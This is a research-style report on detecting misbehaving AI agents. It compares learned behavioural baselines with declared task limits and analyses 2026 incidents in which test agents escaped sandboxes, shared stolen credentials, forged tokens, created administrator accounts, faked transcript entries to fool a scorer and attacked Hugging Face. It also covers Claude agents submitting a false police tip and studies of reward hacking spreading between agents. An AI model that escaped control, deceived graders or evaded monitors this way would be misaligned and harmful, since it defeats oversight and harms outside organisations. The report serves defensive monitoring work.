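When an agent's model changes, the company must build a new baseline without leaving the agent unmonitored. *Recursive Governance* requires the company to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline, and build a new one in a validation run before the agent returns to work. This is safe, but it would interrupt work often if providers update their models often. A staged change would be less disruptive. The company could give the new version 5% of its 600 daily invoices, or 30 a day, while the old version handled the rest.

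After 14 days the monitor would have 420 sessions from the new version, enough to learn its routine but not all of its rare behaviour. If the new version legitimately queried payroll in one session out of 200, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 420 sessions contained such a query. The first one after the full launch would then raise a false alarm. During the trial, the company can rely on checks that need no baseline, such as those for refused requests and certificates used from the wrong machine.

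The invoice company should also keep the old baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that detects when an agent strays from its expected role, learns from users' corrections but runs the same evaluation on the original and updated reference examples. The company could similarly replay a fixed set of staged attacks against both baselines. If the old baseline flags an improper payroll query and the new one does not, the company should find out why. The agent may now handle expense claims, in which case payroll queries are normal.

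### When misuse enters the baseline

Many monitors update their baselines automatically, treating any session that raised no alert as normal. Misuse that the monitor misses then becomes part of the baseline. With ten misuse sessions a day and a 90% detection rate, one a day enters the baseline. After 30 days, the baseline contains 30 misuse sessions among 300,000, or 0.01%. Even this small share matters if no legitimate session used payroll, because those 30 sessions are then the monitor's only examples of payroll use and make the next improper query look familiar.

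This harms some detectors more than others. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. They added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, equal to between 1% and 10% of its original size. Detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours suffered most. This makes sense, because a few planted attacks give the next attack close neighbours, so it looks normal. Several other detectors, including one based on simple histograms, stayed relatively stable.

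A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it handled contamination, so a company that chose its monitor by benchmark score alone could pick one that handles contamination poorly. The test data came from pumps and sensors, so the ranking of detectors may not hold for agents. Ozbek and colleagues also set each threshold on clean data, which a company with undetected misuse could not do.

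As a partial defence, the company could wait 30 days before adding a session to the baseline, and leave out any session that an investigation had linked to misuse by then. The baseline would then always be a month behind, so legitimate changes would cause false alarms for longer.

Slow misuse can outlast any delay, but the version records can help reveal it. If the agent's calls to the vendor registry rise for weeks and no one has changed its model, prompt, tools or tasks, the rise has no authorised explanation, and the monitor should not treat it as normal until someone finds one. An attacker could still time the misuse to coincide with an upgrade, when everyone expects the agent's behaviour to change.

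### When an agent's peers change too

After an agent changes, the monitor can also compare it with its peers. *ProvAgent* (2026), a detector for computer logs, does this with entities that share an identity. The comparison works if most of the peers are behaving properly.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives a reason to doubt that they always will. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could read a shared file containing their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

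In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of team members who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed cheats still copied the behaviour.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters stayed at 12%.

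Vaid did not test any monitor, so the effect on peer comparison is an inference. If one agent in 256 takes an action, the action's surprise score relative to the agent's peers is 8 bits. If 30% take it, the score is 1.7 bits, about the same as for the invoice agent's routine calls to mail. Peer comparison would probably work while only a few agents were cheating and fail as the behaviour spread. For the same reason, it would miss a legitimate change if the company gave every copy a new model on the same day.

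A baseline from before the spread would not have this weakness if the monitor didn't update it automatically. Comparing agents that run on different models might also help. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while several other models usually cheated. But the experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

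Identity records might not show this kind of cheating. Honest and dishonest agents had the same five tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running the tests and submitting the work. They differed in the code they wrote, which an access log would not contain. But the log could show which agents had opened the shared file after the first cheat appeared in it, and an investigator could check those agents' work first.

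## Do declared limits work better than learned baselines?

With a baseline, a monitor checks whether an action is unusual for the agent. It can instead check whether the action is allowed for the agent's current task. This requires declared limits, a written statement of what the agent may touch for that task. For Maria's request about the duplicate expense payment, the limits might be:

```
task: EXP-2291
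instance: spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/invoice-agent/instance/003
may read:
  - ledger/expense_payments, employee 4471
  - payroll/bank_details, employee 4471
may write: nothing
may contact: maria@corp.example.com
expires: 2026-12-03T06:00:00Z
```

Declared limits and learned baselines can each flag a query that the other does not. Suppose the invoice agent looks up employee 4471's bank details for Maria. If it has never queried payroll before, the baseline flags the query, even though it is harmless and the limits allow it. But if the agent routinely looks up bank details for expense claims, and a prompt injection makes it look up a director's during Maria's task, only the limits flag that query.

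| Action | Does the baseline flag it? | Do the limits flag it? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payroll lookup, for employee 4471 | Yes | No | No |
| Lookup of a director's details by an agent that often uses payroll | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the whole payroll table to an outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying a forged invoice that resembles the others | No | No | Yes |

The forged invoice passes both checks because paying invoices is the agent's job. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a refund was within the agent's authorised amount but needed a manager's approval.

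Limits can also flag harmless actions. The query at 02:14 returned 40 rows, which breaks the rule about employee 4471 even if the database always returns rows in batches.

### How AEGIS enforces limits

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built and tested AEGIS, a system that relies mainly on declared limits. They designed it for research computing clusters, where many users' jobs share machines and storage. They were concerned that a hijacked agent passes every identity check and can send data out through the encrypted connection to its language model, which the cluster has to allow.

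AEGIS works in four steps:

1. It gives each agent a signed profile of limits, tied to the ID of the agent's job so that an attacker can't substitute a looser profile. The limits cover files, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents.
2. A collector on each machine watches the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. Every second, it signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
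3. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and grades any violation. It also keeps one access graph for all the agents on the cluster.
4. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the agent down. For more serious ones it cuts off shared storage, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

The researchers staged four types of attack on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time.

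| Attack | Limits the agent broke | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a file on shared storage | Forbidden file and network address | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | Network address | 50 bytes |
| Instructions in the output of a compromised tool | Sensitive file and outgoing data | 519 bytes |
| One agent leaves data for another to send out | Forbidden file and link between agents | 503 bytes |

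The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, mostly because Li and colleagues launched each attack midway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. AEGIS also acts only after a violation. Even at their maximum length of 34 characters, 15 international bank account numbers would fit in 519 bytes.

In a separate simulation of the same attacks, AEGIS caught three of the four without signatures, which are patterns that match known injection text, but it needed them to catch the compromised tool. Turning off any one of three other checks (volume limits, sensitive-file detection or links between agents) also made it miss exactly one attack. A policy that listed only file paths caught none.

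The checks probably match the attacks so neatly because the same researchers built both. The tests show that each mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence about attacks that someone else might invent. Even if the four attacks were a random sample of all attacks, catching all four would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

Li and colleagues also ran the four simulated attacks against other defences. Per-agent analytics, which looks for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time, missed all four. Network inspection, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two. The researchers built these tools themselves, so the result is weak evidence that a well-trained baseline would do badly. Shavit's test, described earlier, is better evidence for declared limits, because checking calls against a plan caught far more hijacks than learned profiles did.

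### What zero false alarms can prove

AEGIS raised no alerts during six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. Some were deliberately difficult, such as two agents with permission to share files and a report that nearly used up its data allowance. But 42 actions are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. If p is the chance of a false alarm per action and the actions are independent, the 95% upper bound on p satisfies

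(1 − p)⁴² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 6.9%

At that rate, an invoice agent that reads 50 purchase orders an hour would cause more than three false alarms an hour. The actions are also not fully independent, because a mistake in one profile could affect every action in that workflow. Counting each workflow as a single trial gives an upper bound of 39% of workflows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out false positives.

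The definition is also a problem, because a monitor that applies its rules correctly alerts only on real violations, but those alerts can still be benign triggers like those in the security operations centres.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Flagging a harmless action because it is new is a mistake usually associated with learned baselines, but here a declared limit caused it. Verified identity didn't help, because the injected instructions ran under the user's own authority.

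*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports that its system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false positives. The system rejects any operation that lacks a valid signature or breaks a written policy. If the invoice company forgot to add a new supplier to its policy, the system would correctly apply the policy and reject a legitimate payment. Even if all 174 cases had been harmless, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 1.7%.

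### Who writes the limits

Declared limits have advantages over learned baselines. They need no training period, so they cover a new agent instance from its first call. An attacker can't shift them by slowly changing the agent's behaviour, and they don't go out of date when the model is updated. Each alert also shows which rule the agent broke, which gives the analyst a starting point for investigating.

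But someone has to write the limits before the agent starts work. In AEGIS, a user can write them by hand, choose a template for a common kind of job, or have a language model infer them from the task description. Li and colleagues still recommend human review where security matters most.

NIST has left open how to do this well. Besides asking about least privilege for unpredictable agents, Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains new tools. Biometric Update reports that NIST's October tenets call for keeping an agent's permissions separate from what it decides to try. The agent therefore shouldn't set its own limits, since a hijacked agent could widen them.

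A company can't rely on an outside agent's description of itself either. Some agents publish an Agent Card, a file that lists their abilities and operator. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms that the agent behaves as its card describes.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well software can derive limits from a task description. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limits based on the department alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions that an agent with full access would hold. Adding a small language model that predicted permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%.

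The model also withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. No version met both of the targets Noyan had set in advance, which were a precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a necessary permission.

If the invoice company's tasks had the same 21% error rate and a monitor raised an alert whenever an agent needed a permission it lacked, 10,000 daily sessions would produce about 2,100 false alarms, compared with about 100 from the company's learned monitor. Limits for a narrow, repetitive job should be more accurate, and newer models may predict permissions better.

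*SkillScope* (2026) reports better results on the related problem of judging whether an action exceeds what a task needs. Its precision and recall (the share of excessive actions caught) were both about 93%. Precision would fall if excessive actions were much rarer in practice than in the test.

Having users write the rules may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's requests. One group approved every action, another used an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

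The rule-writers blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than people asked to approve each action (20.1 percentage points lower) and than automated review (14.5 points lower). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how people answer permission requests than on firm limits, which few participants set.

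### Gaps in the limits

When a limit is too tight, the company can see the resulting refusals and correct the limit. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that uses refusals to improve its policies. The system refuses any action it has no definition for and shows the type of action to an operator, who can then define it. It keeps one record per action type, because a refused agent may retry so often that a record of each attempt would fill the table.

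Limits that are too loose produce no such warning. If the profile for EXP-2291 allowed all of payroll instead of one employee's details, the director's lookup would be an ordinary permitted query. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of AEGIS, since an action that falls in a gap in the limits is not a violation. A baseline can catch some of these actions if they are unusual.

Some permissions are risky only in combination. Reading a database and making web requests may each be fine, but together they let an agent send the data out. Noyan wrote three rules against such combinations and tested them without the task-prediction model. In the three departments where the rules had any effect, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks.

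Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. A monitor could avoid blocking these tasks by waiting until an agent has used one permission and tries to use the other. Identity records can show when this happens. Noyan recommends this approach but did not test it.

### Linking agents to find coordination

An attacker can also divide work between agents so that each stays within its own limits. Suppose one copy of the invoice agent, which may read payroll, saves bank details in a shared folder. The records agent then reads the file and emails it to an outsider. If the agents' limits allow both the shared folder and the email, a monitor can detect the problem only by joining the two agents' logs.

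AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a file path and another reads from it within a set time. The rule caught the coordinated attack, but an attacker could evade it by delaying the read until that time has passed. Legitimate agents also exchange files, so the limits have to state which agents may share data. The tests of harmless activity included only one workflow with two agents, so they are little evidence of how the rule would perform in an office where hundreds of agents share folders.

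*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested language models on attacks spread over several sessions. A model that judged each session separately caught all 26 attacks in one version of the benchmark but only 14 of 26 in the cross-session version. A model that joined the sessions and looked for links between them did no better, catching 23 in the first version and 13 in the second. Selecting the most important messages first reduced false alarms from 7 to 3 in 14 difficult harmless scenarios. The model still missed agents that colluded without any explicit message, because the users' messages contained no trace of the collusion.

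### Combining identity, purpose and behaviour

Declared limits and learned baselines miss different problems, so several proposals from 2026 combine verified identity with a declared purpose and some record of behaviour. Identity alone is not enough even to recognise an agent. Canale and Soulis point out that a chat program and an agent both contact a model service, but only the agent then acts on the machine.

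*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) bases its design on declared expectations and uses anomaly detectors for extra evidence. Brömme cites earlier work by Sekar and colleagues, who similarly combined written specifications of network protocols with anomaly detection.

Brömme's main addition is a way to handle missing evidence. Suppose the invoice agent may change a supplier's bank details only after Maria approves, and the monitor finds a change but no approval. The system marks the approval "unobserved" if the approval log was working and "unknown" if the log had a gap. Neither label means that Maria never approved. The analyst also sees the possible damage as a separate value, so weak evidence of a very harmful action can still get attention.

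| Proposal | Identity | Declared purpose | Behaviour | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Job ID | Limits for each job | System calls and links between agents | Four attacks and 42 harmless actions |
| Kodathala | User's signature on each message | Limits by role and by the values in a call | Rate of calls | 15 models on eight attack scenarios, and a banking benchmark |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Signed operations | Layered policies | Proof that required earlier steps took place | 174 cases |
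| Oswal and Cadeddu | Short-lived workload identity | Actions defined by the customer | Refused actions | Private pilots, with no measured results |
| Brömme | Actor named in each event | Versioned expectations | Observed events and optional anomaly detectors | None |

None of these proposals includes a test of a learned baseline combined with declared limits. The invoice company could refuse actions outside the limits and use the baseline to rank the permitted ones for review. It would then stop the director's lookup automatically, and an analyst would spend a few minutes reviewing Maria's harmless request without delaying her work. A tester would have to run the combination and each method alone on the same sessions, including many harmless ones with new tasks, to find out whether the combination works better.

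## What did identity records and monitoring reveal in real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later reports describe which credentials the agents used, who noticed them and how long that took, although nobody was comparing monitors at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

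Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own response from the investigation, so the account of its alerts below relies on OpenAI's own statements.

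### Many agents, one credential

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran internally. Until early July, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

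Some tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for other ways to get a passing score. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had discovered they could leave notes for one another in the repository. The shared credential already allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

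Because the agents shared a credential, the repository's log has the same problem as the invoice company's svc-finance account. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access. But agents could still use parts of the repository without logging in, so its access records probably identified them even less well than before.

The agents on the message board chose their own names. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A second agent with the same task later took a similar name and became a leading coordinator. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it. This delegation involved no token exchange, so an authorisation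 server would have had no record of it.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong at least four times:

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | The report gives no response |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks machines for ways to connect | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
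| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had made the repository unavailable | Responders found an unauthorised account, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to the repository | Responders began to stop ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

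The 27 June decision to let the run continue is the most instructive because the monitoring had worked. Responders knew that the activity came from ExploitGym and that agents were using the repository as a message board. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. A likely reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. Port sweeps may be common in such a test whether or not an agent is misbehaving, in which case another sweep would be weak evidence of misbehavior.

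A new administrator account is harder to excuse as part of the test. On the evening of 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in the repository, nine minutes apart. An alert for every administrator account created outside an approved process would have flagged both, without needing a baseline of normal behaviour. Instead, responders found evidence of an unauthorised account nine days later, while investigating the outage. By 20 July they had to remove another 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The alert might not have helped, though, because responders had let the run continue after the port sweep and might have dismissed this alert too.

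### Acting under other people's names

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Any agent that read the board could then act as one of those users, and Hugging Face's access log would have shown the user's name.

Over the next three days, the names changed repeatedly. Agents took credentials from Hugging Face's own machines, including keys for its cloud accounts, code repositories and private network. They used an internal connector to list about 54 places where the company ran its software. According to a summary by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, that connector relied on a single shared credential, so the same weakness appeared at both companies.

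The agents also stole token-signing keys from the companies and used them to forge tokens. They used one forged token to get a 731 MB private file from a Hugging Face user's account. A service that checks only the signature can't distinguish such a token from a real one. A monitor could detect the forgery by comparing every token used with the issuer's log, because the issuer has no record of a token it never signed. Neither company reports having made this comparison at the time.

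### How each company noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's anomaly detection with finding an intrusion. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in security records. The company says it found the intrusion by correlating several signals, but it doesn't list them. This kind of triage therefore succeeded in a real incident, but it is unclear how much identity records contributed.

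The first agent ran a command on Hugging Face's production machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, between 32 and 56 hours later. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

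The attack was also shrinking before the cut-off, possibly for reasons unrelated to detection. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended them but could not find out why.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Its alert on 19 July came from a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. That alert was the clearest example of identity monitoring in the incident, because a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by the repository's roles. But the alert identified only the repository, and staff had to trace the activity to ExploitGym. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors.

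### How two investigations became one

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with a third company. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the third company's account and the network name of OpenAI's repository.

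Because each credential is unique, the companies could match the two sets of evidence by finding the same credential in both. They didn't need to know which agent had used it. However, they didn't make the match until a week after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face would probably not have found out sooner if the agents had had verified identities, because an agent that uses someone else's credential has no reason to present its own as well. OpenAI could have put a gateway on every outgoing connection and logged which agent sent each request, but the log would have helped only if the agents could not avoid the gateway. These agents had reached the internet by getting around OpenAI's network controls.

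### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later timeline about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures:

| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
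| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and removing traces |

The total therefore includes activity before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face analysed the log with its own AI agents, which it says reduced days of work to hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

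Wijk and colleagues worked out which agent did what by tracing messages on the message board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. From a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that the agents in their data set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so overall they had slightly more than 90% of that activity.

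The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, not the times of individual actions. The researchers estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Because most transcripts were too long to read in full, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. A log that recorded a time and a verified instance name for every action would have made much of this tracing unnecessary, though it would not have explained the agents' reasoning.

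About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries. Agents believed that an automated scorer would read the transcript to check for cheating, so they found a way to make it show one command while a different one ran. The cases the researchers found were small tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means only that its logs accurately recorded what each agent received. The false entries are a practical reason to build baselines from logs that agents cannot alter, as Parnes recommends.

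The transcripts revealed something about motive that access logs could not. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat the evaluation and had inferred that the company might host the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers but feared that the scorer would reject them because of a check that OpenAI was not actually running.

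### Where separate identities might have helped

None of the reports tests whether separate identities or baselines would have changed the outcome, so any answer is an inference. The message board was probably the best opportunity for detection. An agent that only installs packages has little reason to create folders in the repository, yet the 1,200 agents posted an average of about 58 messages and files each. This would have been easy to see in a separate record for each agent, but in a shared or anonymous record it was mixed with the activity of tens of thousands of other agents.

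A learned baseline might still have missed it, because agents had written files to the repository since April and the behaviour could already have been part of the training period. OpenAI wiped the repository on 6 July, but restarting the baseline then would not have solved the problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that ordinary use of the repository produced under 5% of the non-message entries in the part that served as the main board, so a monitor trained on those entries would have learned mostly from misuse.

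The result of comparing each agent with its peers would have depended on which peers were chosen. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part, so attacking was normal in that group. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, which gives a surprise score of 4.8 bits. That is noticeable, but lower than the score for the invoice agent's routine call to the vendor registry.

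Declared limits look more promising here. An ExploitGym agent needs to read packages and attack its assigned target, but not to write to the repository or contact Hugging Face. Limits based on these needs would have separated the expected hacking from the rest by target rather than by type of behaviour. They would not have stopped an agent that had gained control of the system enforcing them.

Hugging Face could have detected the use of stolen credentials if an account connected from an unfamiliar network address or wrote data for the first time. It did reject some agents as bots because they connected from an OpenAI server, and the agents looked for workarounds. Once agents controlled a production machine, its address and account were both genuine, so detection would have depended on new targets or refused requests. OpenAI's report mentions refusals when one agent tried to read more of Hugging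 Face's stored secrets. An access graph could have linked the production machine to the other systems reached from it, but it would have traced the activity only to that machine, not to a named agent at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is setting a common standard for monitoring identity and access, networks and administrative actions across its research systems. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched. The report describes tools that can stop agents by type, workload or evaluation task, but it doesn't announce a separate verified identity for every agent.

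The largest change is to how OpenAI monitors the models' written reasoning. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company made this assessment after studying the incident and gives no false-positive rate. If the monitor raises many false alarms, a rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will be hard to maintain.

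### Anthropic's much longer delays

Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found cases dating back to April in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. This first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from other tests with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that set (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026).

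The less severe cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (published 9 October 2026) raise a different identity problem. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was creating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The form accepted anonymous tips, and the model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no credential to check and no identity to compare with a baseline.

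Anthropic discovered the false tip that Claude had sent to a Philadelphia crime website on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police learned of it nine days after that. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had limited the harm, but nobody had learned from it that an AI agent was involved. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

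The same questions give quite different answers across these cases:

| Event | Credential the agent used | Who noticed first | Delay | Main records for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New administrator accounts in OpenAI's repository | A shared credential, then an administrator token | OpenAI, after an outage | 9 days | Repository records |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Other users' and services' credentials | Hugging Face, from correlated signals | At most 56 hours to cut off access | Action logs, message board and transcripts |
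| Claude's access to outside systems in January | Not published | Anthropic, in a transcript review | At least 6 months | Transcripts |
| False police tip | None | Anthropic | 72 days | Transcript and police tip records |

Declared limits might not have prevented the false tip. The model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A technical block on submitting forms would have prevented the submissions in both tests.

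Two other cases involved valid tokens that did not identify a particular user. Claude Mythos 5 took working tokens from the settings that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the usual fee. In the agencies' logs, these queries may have looked like ordinary visits to the map or dashboard. An unusual number or type of queries could have raised an alert, but distinguishing the agent from other visitors would have required more evidence.

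Anthropic has since added a classifier, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also added detectors for the behaviour seen in them. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that these detectors blocked every described case when the company tested them. Since Anthropic already knew the cases, the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle new ones.

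### Missing successes and ordinary alerts

Published cases are a biased sample of monitoring outcomes, because a company may have no incident to disclose if a monitor blocks an agent's first attempt to use a password it found. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often monitoring prevents an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such a log would give a better count of failures, but it would also need to include blocked attempts for anyone to calculate a detection rate.

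OpenAI and Hugging Face also don't report how many false alarms they had. OpenAI describes the port-sweep alert of 27 June but not how many similar alerts its staff received that month. Letting the run continue looks careless if there were two, but many trained responders might have made the same decision if there were 500 and the rest were harmless. Hugging Face gives no figure for the routine noise its language model filters out.

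Anthropic comes closest to showing how much work is involved. After finding the January incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts per incident, although one incident can cover several transcripts and the first stage was deliberately broad. This was a one-time search of old records, so the figures don't show how many alerts a live monitor would send people on an ordinary day.
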